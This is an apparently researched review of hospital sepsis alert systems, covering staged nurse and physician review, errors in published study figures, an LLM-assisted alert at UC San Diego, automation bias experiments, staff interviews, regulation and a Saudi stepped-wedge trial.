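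The 58 lost cases are patients who had a culture and antibiotics even though providers judged that they did not have sepsis. Some may have had an infection without sepsis, in which case providers were right to dismiss them. But 14 of the 58 (24%) died or left for hospice care, compared with 17% of the patients whose alerts counted as confirmed. The numbers are small, and very ill patients with another main diagnosis could account for some of the difference. Discharge codes give a second estimate of the loss. Of the 139 patients whom providers assessed and dismissed, about 33 left hospital with a sepsis code on their record. They make up about 16% of all assessed patients with such a code, close to the 21% from the first method.

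Balamuth and colleagues used a stricter standard. Investigators applied consensus criteria for severe sepsis and septic shock to the children's records. They knew what the physicians had decided but not which children the algorithm had flagged. The physicians did not see the alert, because the researchers ran the algorithm on the records afterwards. A physician's judgement counted as positive if the team had ordered the hospital's sepsis pathway.

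The algorithm flagged 81 of the 88 children with severe sepsis, along with 3,220 children without it. The physicians had recognised 60 of those 81. Requiring both an alert and a physician's agreement would have raised the PPV from 2.5% to 47.6% and lowered the sensitivity from 92.1% to 68.2%. A live alert might have made some physicians look again at the 21 children they missed, so the drop in sensitivity could be smaller. Some of the 21 may also have received treatment for sepsis without the pathway order.

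Unusually, this study has both judgements for every child, including those the algorithm did not flag, so we can calculate how often the algorithm and the physicians erred on the same patients. If their errors had been independent, both would have detected 59 of the children with sepsis, and both detected 60. Among children without sepsis, independent errors would have led both to raise a false alarm for about 16, but both did so for 66. Physicians wrongly suspected sepsis in 2% of the children the algorithm had falsely flagged and in 0.2% of the other children without sepsis.

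The correlation was about 0.10 in both groups. Even this weak dependence quadrupled the number of false alarms expected to pass review, but it barely changed the number of detected cases. The resulting 66 false alarms were still manageable because the physicians rarely suspected sepsis.

The worked example's results change considerably when these measured rates replace the assumed ones. If review lost 26% of the flagged sepsis cases, as in Philadelphia, the chain would miss 118 of the 300 patients with sepsis instead of 90. At the rates in Amland and colleagues' main table, it would miss 101 and leave 245 false alarms instead of 37.

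### Mislabelled figures in the Qatar study

Mustafa and colleagues report a sensitivity of 9.7% and a specificity of 87.6% for the alert. Their own counts give different results:

| | Met the sepsis criteria | Did not meet them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 64 | 595 | 659 |
| No alert | 156 | 1,107 | 1,263 |
| Total | 220 | 1,702 | 1,922 |

The paper appears to have swapped the labels for sensitivity and specificity with those for the predictive values. It prints 29.1% and 65% as the predictive values, but 29.1% (64 of 220) is the sensitivity and 65.0% (1,107 of 1,702) is the specificity. The positive predictive value is 9.7% (64 of 659), and the negative predictive value, the share of children without an alert who did not meet the criteria, is 87.6%.

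After the correction, the alert's sensitivity and specificity are both low, which overturns the paper's conclusion that specificity is relatively high. Children with an alert were slightly less likely to meet the criteria than children without one (9.7% versus 12.4%).

The thresholds may be part of the reason. As printed, they are the same for all ages up to 14. A pulse below 90 or a breathing rate below 25 counts as abnormal. A healthy ten-year-old with a pulse of 80 and 20 breaths a minute would meet two of the five criteria, and the alert fires at three, or at two with a sign of organ dysfunction. The software is a version of the Cerner system that Amland and colleagues tested in adults.

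The same mix-up affects the figures for clinicians. The paper reports a sensitivity of 34.3% for clinical suspicion, higher than the alert's, but this is the share of children clinicians suspected of having sepsis who met the criteria (12 of 35). The sensitivity was 5.5%, or 12 of the 220 children who met the criteria. The comparison with the alert is unfair in any case, because none of the 35 children had triggered an alert.

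Physicians concluded that 60 of the 659 flagged children had sepsis. Across the whole study, they identified only 30 of the 220 children who met the criteria for true sepsis, so they confirmed at most 30 of the 64 flagged children who met them. The table of four studies therefore lists a loss of at least 53%. This figure deserves little weight because the paper describes its criteria only loosely and reports that physicians judged 114 children to have sepsis, although its subgroups add up to 72.

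### Cases that clinicians found without an alert

Balamuth's team later tested a different alert in live use at the Philadelphia hospital. Relias Media's *Two-stage Screening Tool Improves Identification of Young Sepsis Patients in ED* describes the process. The software first flags children whose pulse is fast for their age or whose blood pressure is low. A nurse then answers screening questions, which rule out children with no sign of infection. An alert counts as positive only if there is concern about infection and the child also has an abnormal mental state, a high-risk condition or abnormal capillary refill (the time colour takes to return to skin after pressure). After a positive alert, the team huddles at the bedside to decide whether to start the sepsis protocol. The process also lets staff who are worried about a child call a huddle without an alert.

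In 96,472 visits with the system running, 326 children had severe sepsis. The alert was positive for 1,112 children, including 281 of the 326, so its sensitivity was 86.2% and its PPV was about 25%. Clinicians identified 43 of the 45 children whom the alert had missed. Together, the alert and the clinicians had a sensitivity of 99.4%, and the specificity stayed at 99.1%.

These figures are not reliable evidence that the parallel path makes up for almost everything the algorithm misses, because the study counted any child who started the sepsis protocol in the emergency department as a case of severe sepsis. A clinician who suspected sepsis and started the protocol was therefore automatically correct. The team's earlier study is a better test because its case definition did not depend on treatment. In that study, physicians recognised four of the seven children with severe sepsis whom the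 algorithm had not flagged. The sample is tiny, but the result is close to the one-half share in the worked example.

The unflagged cases can be hard for anyone to detect. One child in the earlier study looked well and had normal vital signs in the emergency department, then deteriorated on a ward 12 hours later.

In the earlier study, the parallel path, which counted a child as positive if either the algorithm or the physician suspected sepsis, added only 29 false alarms to the algorithm's 3,220. This would be little extra work for a hospital whose staff already check the flags.

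In live use, the huddle did not act on roughly 6% of true cases, the smallest loss in any of these studies. Relias Media's *EHR-based alert system can significantly decrease missed pediatric sepsis* reports that 23.8% of the children with a positive alert, or about 265, went on the protocol. That leaves around 16 of the 281 true cases. A team that examines the child together may well dismiss fewer true cases than a physician alone, though the generous case definition also lowers the figure. Many of the missed children had complex conditions such as developmental delays, which can make a change in mental state hard to recognise.

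ACEP's *New pediatric protocol reduces missed sepsis diagnoses by 76 percent* (2017) reports that the emergency department missed 17% of sepsis cases before the alert and 4% afterwards. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other improvements in care could explain part of the drop.

The study does not show how many true cases the nurses' answers ruled out. Its accuracy figures for the alert already include those answers, so if a nurse wrongly judged that a child had no infection, that child is counted as a case the alert missed.

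### A language model that reads the notes

UC San Diego has added another check before the flag reaches a nurse. Its algorithm, COMPOSER, uses measurements, diagnoses and medicines but not clinicians' notes. The new version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a large language model, a program that can read and write text. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

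COMPOSER scores each emergency patient from 0 to 1 every hour. It always sends an alert for a score above 0.75 and never for one below 0.5. For scores in between, where false alarms are most common, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs such as abdominal pain, fever or fluid in the lungs. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank the likelihood of severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, including heart failure and a clot in the lung. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model has also found a suspected bacterial infection in the notes.

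The researchers ran the system in silent mode on 754 emergency encounters in May and June 2024:

| | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.86 |

The new version cut false alarms by 75% with no loss of sensitivity, a better trade-off than any of the human reviewers achieved. But COMPOSER alone used a threshold of 0.6, while the new version considers patients who score 0.5 or higher. The extra true cases between 0.5 and 0.6 could offset true cases that the language model dismissed, and the paper does not report the two separately.

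The scoring rules also favoured the new version. For a patient with sepsis, the alert counted as correct if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five. For a patient without sepsis, it counted as a false alarm only if severe sepsis ranked first. A patient with heart failure but no sepsis could therefore set off an alert that did not count against the system, if severe sepsis ranked second. The sensitivity is also too high for the whole process, because the study left out every patient whose score never rose above 0.5.

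Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a PPV of 35.1% in an earlier set of patients. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is far weaker than those available in 2026, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

A language model can find information that the structured record lacks, such as an account of the symptoms or a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, but much of this information comes from the physician. If the physician has written that pneumonia is likely, the model will find a suspicion of infection, and the alert will partly reflect the physician's opinion. The researchers limited this problem by excluding patients who had already received antibiotics, but a physician can write down a suspicion well before treatment starts.

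### Why dismissal rates are a weak measure of error

The hospital began using the language model's results in live alerts in August 2024. The main outcome in a conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), is the share of alerts to which staff responded "no infection suspected". This share fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics was 140 minutes before the change and 112 minutes after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

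According to the abstract, the lower rate is a sign that the alerts had become more useful, and there is some support for this. Shashikumar and colleagues had two physicians review the charts of 50 patients with false alarms from the new version. The physicians agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went off, which leaves 38% without one. If staff dismissed only the false alarms in patients with no suspected infection, then at the PPVs from the silent test they would dismiss about 28% of the old alerts and 16% of the new ones, which is not far from what happened. The match may be partly luck, since the review was small and covered only false alarms from the new version.

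Although the dismissal rate fell, the average number of alerts rose from about 127 a month before the change (2,539 in 20 months) to about 247 a month after it (1,978 in eight months). In the silent test, however, the new version would have flagged fewer than half as many patients as the old one. The abstract does not explain the increase, which might come from a change in patient numbers or in how the researchers counted alerts. If the counts are comparable, staff dismissed about 35 alerts a month before the change and about 50 after it.

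A dismissal rate also combines correct and incorrect dismissals. In the worked example, the nurse dismisses 1,474 false alarms and about 25 true cases, or 72% of all flags. If the nurse recognised 70% of true cases instead of 90%, wrong dismissals would triple to about 74, but the dismissal rate would rise only to 74%. A hospital would probably attribute such a small change to chance.

The dismissal rate can also fall for bad reasons. A nurse who is too busy to examine patients, or who trusts the software too much, may accept nearly every flag. The rate would then look excellent, even though the physician would receive almost all of the algorithm's false alarms. To interpret the rate, a hospital has to find out which of the dismissed patients had sepsis.

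### When nobody checks the unflagged patients

Sensitivity is especially hard to measure because staff rarely investigate patients the algorithm did not flag. Statisticians call this verification bias, the error that results when a test's outcome affects who is properly checked for the disease.

In the worked example, the algorithm flags 246 of the 300 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. A hospital that checks only the flagged patients will find none of the 54 missed cases, so the algorithm's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The nurse's review will appear to lower it to 90%, when the true figure for the two stages together is 74%. If the hospital checks only the patients whom the nurse passes on, it will find none of the cases missed at either stage.

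Amland and colleagues looked for missed cases, but with a weaker method than they used for flagged patients. A flagged patient counted as a true case if they had a culture and an antibiotic. An unflagged patient counted only if the hospital had recorded a diagnosis code for sepsis at discharge, and hospitals often leave that code out. Among the flagged patients, 304 counted as true cases, but only about 229 had a sepsis code. If the same proportion of unflagged cases went uncoded, there would be about 154 missed cases instead of 116. The alert's sensitivity would fall from 72% to 66%, and the sensitivity of the two stages together would fall from 59% to 54%.

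Even these figures may be too high. Hospitals coded sepsis for 90% of the flagged patients in the most severe group but only 63% of those in the mildest provider-confirmed group. The unflagged patients mostly had milder sepsis, so a larger share of them probably went uncoded. Milder sepsis can still be dangerous, as 14 of the 116 died or left for hospice care.

The chart review at UC San Diego has a similar limit. It covered 50 patients with false alarms and found that many might benefit from an alert after all. There was no matching review of patients who received no alert, some of whom may have had sepsis that the case definition missed.

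The usual remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged patients with the same care as the flagged ones. Only one of the ten studies that Hwang and colleagues reviewed did anything like this, using 300 randomly selected patients from a period when the alert had not gone off. Samples of a few hundred give only a rough estimate of missed cases. The worked example has 7,911 unflagged patients, and reviewing 500 of their charts would turn up three or four cases on average. A hospital that found three would estimate about 47 missed cases in total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 139.

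Sampling patients whom the nurse dismissed is more efficient. About 25 of the 1,499 dismissed flags in the example are true cases, so reviewing 500 of those charts would find about eight. A hospital could also review more charts from patients who scored just below the alert threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common, and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

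## How nurses and doctors judge alerts: experiments, interviews and surveys

The physicians in Philadelphia agreed with the algorithm's false alarms more often than chance would predict, even though they never saw its alerts. When staff do see the alerts, the alerts can also influence their judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite evidence to the contrary. It leads staff to accept false alarms during review, and it can keep them from suspecting sepsis in a patient the algorithm hasn't flagged. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when most prove false or unhelpful, and it can lead staff to dismiss true cases.

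Experiments can measure how often nurses and doctors misjudge alerts, but only under artificial conditions. Interviews and surveys describe real work and can suggest why these errors happen, but they don't measure how often.

### An experiment with withheld predictions

Selective prediction is a proposed remedy for automation bias in which the software withholds outputs likely to mislead and leaves the clinician to decide alone. Its designers usually assume that the clinician will then decide as if there were no software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of them physicians or physician assistants in hospital medicine.

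The patients in these cases had acute respiratory failure, not sepsis. The three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions per patient.

Each clinician read nine cases online, drawn from a set of 45 based on real patients. They read the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each possible cause. The other 134 saw the same scores, but with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any score the researchers expected to mislead them. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral told them nothing about whether the patient had the condition. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to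 withhold, and deliberately withheld a few correct ones because a real system would make such mistakes.

The results below cover only the conditions that the model mostly got wrong. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with a condition that the clinician did not treat for it.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
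| False-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores increased both false positives and missed cases. Withholding them returned false positives to the starting level but did not reduce missed cases. Patients in this group who had the condition usually got a low score, so the 41% is roughly the miss rate among clinicians who saw a wrong score of "unlikely". Clinicians who saw no score missed just as many cases.

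Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a negative result, even though they had confirmed that it was not one. But that misreading should also have pushed false positives below 40%, which did not happen. The researchers also suggest that the causes with a score on the screen came to mind more easily than the cause without one. This would matter less for a sepsis alert, which concerns a single condition.

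Clinicians always judged the unaided cases first, so fatigue or practice could account for part of the difference between their results with and without AI. The two groups with AI were randomised, but the paper tests each only against the unaided cases, and the confidence intervals are wide. The five-point gain in accuracy from withholding scores is therefore uncertain.

Experience with decision support software may limit the rise in missed cases when a model defers. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software in practice, the miss rate rose from 30% to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had, it rose from 35% to 37%. However, those who had used it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

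Unlike these deferrals, the absence of a flag from a sepsis algorithm carries information. In the worked example, a patient's chance of sepsis is 3% before screening and 0.7% without a flag, so staff are right to be somewhat less suspicious, but they do harm when they also discount what they see at the bedside.

As a rough illustration, if the lack of a flag reduced detection by staff in the same proportion as the deferrals did, from 69% to 58%, usual care would catch about 23 of the 54 unflagged cases instead of 27, and total misses would rise from 63 to 67. A false flag might have a larger effect. If it raised the nurse's false-positive rate in the same proportion as the wrong scores did, from 20% to 27.5%, about 507 false alarms would pass the nurse's review instead of 369. Automation bias therefore adds to the conditional dependence that comes from the patients and their records.

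These proportions may not hold on a real ward. The clinicians typically spent about 20 minutes on all nine cases, with no patient to examine and no others waiting. A nurse at the bedside can check a doubtful score by examining the patient, which should weaken automation bias, but the nurse may have four other patients and little time for this check.

### When most patients do not have sepsis

People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to stop sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a find. It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to nurses reading charts, but sepsis screening has the conditions for it.

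Staged review changes how rare sepsis is among the patients each reviewer sees. In the worked example, 3% of all patients have sepsis, compared with 12% of those who reach the nurse and 38% of those who reach the physician. The algorithm may therefore help the nurse stay attentive, even though most flags are false. The effect of rarity should be worst for staff who have to notice sepsis in the unflagged patients, only one in 146 of whom has it.

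Few experiments use a set of patients who are nearly all healthy, because they would need a huge number of cases. In the data behind the respiratory experiment, 31% of patients had pneumonia. Studies in which the condition is this common could underestimate the miss rate on a ward where it is rare.

In another vignette study, by contrast, all eight cases were real patients with sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians at three medical centres read these cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians who read one sepsis case after another may become too ready to treat, so they would probably start later on a ward.

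Still, the result helps explain why physicians often find alerts unhelpful. At Emory and MetroHealth, Epic's second model flagged septic patients a median of less than five hours before Sepsis-3 onset. If physicians there acted as early as the clinicians in the survey, more than half of the correct flags would be for patients already on antibiotics.

### How physicians use AI information in treatment

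An alert indicates that a patient may have sepsis, but the physician also has to decide how to treat the patient. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied how intensive care physicians use AI information to choose between fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and diuretics, which remove excess fluid. The researchers observed and interviewed six care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they worked through complex sepsis cases with prototype software.

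The prototypes offered eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan. In one prototype, the physician could select a plan and see the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan and how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients.

Some kinds of information helped physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, while others led them to consider alternatives or prefer a particular plan. Physicians valued information that was relevant to the decision they were making and added to what they already knew. Many existing tools, however, are most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need the least help.

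This suggests that in staged review, a flag alone gives the physician little information, and that the reasons for the flag or the nurse's findings may be more useful than the fact that the algorithm and the nurse agree. But Sivaraman and colleagues examined how the physicians reasoned, not how many errors they made. Thinking aloud may also make people more deliberate than they would be on a night shift.

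### What staff report about alerts

Surveys show that professions differ widely in how they judge sepsis alerts. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert, 2019) surveyed nurses and providers about an alert for severe sepsis at the University of Pennsylvania. Thirty percent of the nurses but only 9% of the providers said the alert changed the patient's management. Six hours later, 42% of the nurses and 16% of the providers considered it helpful.

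The paper concludes that perceptions of the system were poor, but the 9% figure does not prove that the alert was useless. At the PPV in the worked example, even clinicians who responded ideally to the flags would start sepsis treatment in fewer than one in eight flagged patients, and the few useful alerts may matter a great deal.

A more recent survey from the UC San Diego group behind COMPOSER found more positive views. Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* that staff received the alert favourably overall and that less experienced providers were more likely to see a benefit.

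The staff who find alerts most useful may also be the ones most misled by wrong alerts. In the respiratory experiment, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. This comparison was exploratory, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for sepsis alerts in live use. If it does, hospitals should be careful about assuming that an alert is safe because staff like it.

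Alert fatigue is harder to establish from what staff report. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that Epic's first model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that staff respond to only 6–45% of alerts from many other decision support systems. Like dismissal rates, these figures do not separate fatigue from correct rejection of false alarms. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether staff attend less to true alerts after a run of false ones.

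*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found that clinicians valued predictions when the patient's data were unclear and when the alert came with specific steps to take.

### The nurses who make the calls at Duke

Sepsis Watch puts a nurse between the algorithm and the physician. Its application shows every emergency patient as a coloured card: black for patients who already meet the sepsis criteria, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital reads the charts of patients with black or red cards and calls the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse then follows the patient's progress through the sepsis bundle.

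*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report by Elish and Watkins, describes the "repair work" needed to make this work. According to the report, the software disrupted relationships that the nurses then had to mend, and this labour was often hidden and undervalued. Royer (2020), summarising the report, writes that the calls reversed the usual hierarchy, because a nurse who had never seen the patient was now raising a possible diagnosis with a senior physician who might have just examined the patient.

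Physicians sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked why the software had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

The nurses developed tactics to make physicians more receptive to their calls. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). The nurses combined several patients from the same area into one call and avoided the minutes before a shift change. They asked whether it was a good time to talk, and mentioned a detail from the chart to show they had read it. Physicians said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up message than a person on the phone, though they also found the calls disruptive.

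Some of this care caused delays. Nurses were uncomfortable calling about a patient with little in the record, so they often waited for more results. One nurse described waiting an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation.

The interviews also show how the algorithm, nurse and doctor can end up relying on the same judgment. One physician said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. A nurse said that the emergency staff's notes were the main thing to look for in the chart. A physician who mildly suspects sepsis can therefore get a call that sounds like independent confirmation but stems from that same suspicion.

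When the physician disagreed, the nurse usually deferred. "I don't try to argue with them," one said, explaining that the physician knew the patient while the nurse was looking at a screen. That is reasonable for a remote reviewer, but it means the nurse's call can do little to correct a physician who wrongly rules out sepsis. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This spares physicians many pointless interruptions, but some wrongly dismissed cases no longer get a second look.

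A call can affect care even if the physician rejects it. Some physicians who distrusted an output said they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Another described becoming more vigilant about sepsis in general, while half expecting the phone to ring. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether such reminders, rather than the algorithm's warnings, explained the improvement in care that hospital managers reported. If so, the calls may also help patients the algorithm hasn't flagged, by making physicians more likely to suspect sepsis on their own.

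One physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. The study cannot show how common such misses were. Four of the 15 participants had helped to design the programme, which may have made the account more favourable.

### Reading the alert at the bedside

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, shows its alerts to the clinicians treating the patient. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used it for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. The interviewees described it as a "second pair of eyes" that drew their attention to a patient or helped them decide whom to see next. They said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it.

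Unlike the physicians who questioned Sarro, these clinicians did not much care how the software reached its result. They had less reason to, since TREWS listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones, and they could examine the patient. At this hospital, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Clinicians had asked for this because they distrusted warnings they could not verify. The hospital accepted somewhat later alerts so that staff would take them more seriously.

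The physicians said that an alert could make them consider sepsis without "swaying" them. This is weak evidence that they were free of automation bias, because people who follow a wrong output generally think they are using their own judgement. Only a comparison with unaided decisions can show whether the alert influenced them. One interviewee feared that many other people would follow a tool's instructions and "stop assessing".

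The sample also favoured the system because it consisted of clinicians who agreed to an interview at a single hospital where staff had taken to TREWS. The paper's listed affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company that the developer of TREWS founded to sell sepsis software.

### Who can overrule an alert

When the nurse Adam Hart refused to start fluids in Henderson, his objection looked like defiance, and a physician settled the matter only after overhearing the argument. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, and that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. A hospital that wants nurses to act as a check would need a more dependable way to resolve their objections, such as a rule that an objection suspends the protocol until a physician has seen the patient.

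Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He says hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems. If his estimate is right, about half of these alerts are correct, compared with only about an eighth to a quarter of the flags from most sepsis algorithms. Even alerts that are correct this often can crowd out other work if staff may not decide which ones can wait.

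At UC Davis Health, the dispute was over BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs in a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and representative of the California Nurses Association, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced it. She says nurses who asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts got few clear answers and came across as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, explaining that the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says nurses were recognising the sickest patients sooner than the sensor did.

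In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association complained to a city council committee that some large private hospitals were investing in AI while their wards were short of nurses. The union's president, Nancy Hagans, says that hospitals sometimes bypass the safeguards that used to govern new medical technology. About 15,000 nurses in the city were on strike in mid-January 2026, though their demands concerned staffing and workplace protections more broadly.

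These accounts come from people on both sides who have a stake in the outcome, and a reporter is more likely to hear about a nurse who was right to refuse than about one who was wrong. The accounts show that an alert can pressure staff to comply, but a hospital would have to review overridden alerts systematically to learn how often staff were right to override them.

When Sepsis Watch began, some physicians feared a lawsuit if they decided against treating a patient after a call and the patient then developed sepsis. Clinicians who used TREWS worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, even where a clinician disagreed, and so cause overtreatment. An alert on the record makes a missed case look worse in hindsight, while unnecessary antibiotics seldom lead to a complaint. Physicians may therefore agree with a flag to protect themselves, which has the same effect on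 error rates as automation bias.

US regulation of decision support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice for themselves. A 2016 law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) says that software for time-critical decisions may not allow such a review. Such software remains a regulated device, and the agency cites automation bias as a concern, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. A summary by the CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that the agency regulates. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software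 Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance still does not define "time-critical". In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that its product had become the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive FDA clearance (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*).

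## Randomised trials of sepsis alerts in hospitals

Experiments with written cases can show whether an alert changes a clinician's judgement, but not whether it helps patients. To measure that, a hospital has to choose at random which patients' alerts clinicians see. Few hospitals have done so. Of the 22 studies of emergency department alerts in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, only one was a randomised trial.

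Randomising individual patients makes the two groups closely comparable, but the same nurses and physicians treat both. They can apply what they learn from the visible alerts to patients whose alerts are hidden, which makes the alert look less useful than it is. *RCT of Sepsis Machine Learning Algorithm*, the plan for one such trial, explains that researchers often randomise whole clusters, such as wards, to limit this contamination. But a trial has far fewer wards than patients, so randomising by ward gives a less precise result.

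### A simple rule on 45 Saudi wards

The largest trial with published results, SCREEN, ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Arabi and colleagues planned for software to check the vital signs that nurses entered every four hours and the consciousness score they entered every 12. It would raise an alert when a patient had two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours. This rule did not come from machine learning, so SCREEN provides evidence about prompting staff but little evidence about the machine-learning models that many hospitals now use.

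The nurse had a smaller role than in a staged design, relaying alerts without filtering them. A pop-up message prompted the bedside nurse to notify the medical team of every alert and to record that a physician had received it. The physician, who alone could dismiss an alert, then assessed the patient and answered whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. A "yes" switched the alert off for 24 hours and a "no" for 12.

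The hospitals trained the staff of each ward before its alert went live. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) sets targets of 15 minutes for the nurse to acknowledge the alert and 30 minutes for the physician. Ward managers could follow both acknowledgements on a dashboard. SCREEN tested the alert together with the training, targets and dashboard.

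Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts in the control group and the wards switch to the new system in random order. Five wards switched at each of nine steps, and the software ran in silent mode on each ward until that ward switched. In the trial's results below, the adjusted ratios are relative risks for the first two rows and odds ratios for the others.

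| Outcome by day 90 | Alert shown (29,442 patients) | Alert hidden (30,613 patients) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
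| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and physicians for 72%. Patients whose alerts were shown to staff were more likely than those whose alerts stayed hidden to have a lactate test within 12 hours (14.2% versus 10.3%), intravenous fluids within 12 hours (14.4% versus 6.8%) and new antibiotics during their stay on the ward (80.8% versus 72.2%).

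The fall in deaths, however, appears only after statistical adjustment. This design requires some adjustment because the control data come mostly from the early months and the alert data mostly from the later ones. On the planned schedule, months with the alert came on average more than seven months later than months without it. COVID-19 also arrived during the trial, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had a COVID-19 diagnosis at admission, compared with 5.2% in the control group.

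The adjusted result corresponds to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in the alert group. The adjustment implies that about 1,080 patients in the alert group would have died without the alert, compared with 924 at the control group's crude death rate. The pandemic could explain this gap, because the alert group had about 1,900 more COVID-19 patients than it would have had at the control group's COVID-19 rate. If the death rate among these extra patients was eight percentage points higher than among other patients, that alone would account for the gap.

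Other figures are harder to reconcile with such a large benefit. Only 14.6% of patients in the alert group triggered the rule, compared with 17.6% in the control group, which is odd if the alert group was sicker. If the alert helped only the patients who triggered it, as the trial's planners assumed, all 143 prevented deaths were among those 4,299 patients. About 370 more of them received new antibiotics than would have at the control group's rate, and about 330 more received early fluids. Preventing one death for every two or three additional patients treated would be extraordinary. Earlier treatment of the other patients, or closer attention from nurses, may also have helped, but the true effect is probably smaller than the 15% reduction in the table.

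The analysis also has to separate the effect of the alert from any gradual improvement in care. All five hospitals began a sepsis awareness campaign at the start of the trial, and any benefit that grew over time would have gone mostly to the alert group. The analysis plan includes fixed effects for the hospital and for wards set aside for COVID-19, but it adjusts for time with random effects, which may remove less of a steady trend than a fixed effect for each period would.

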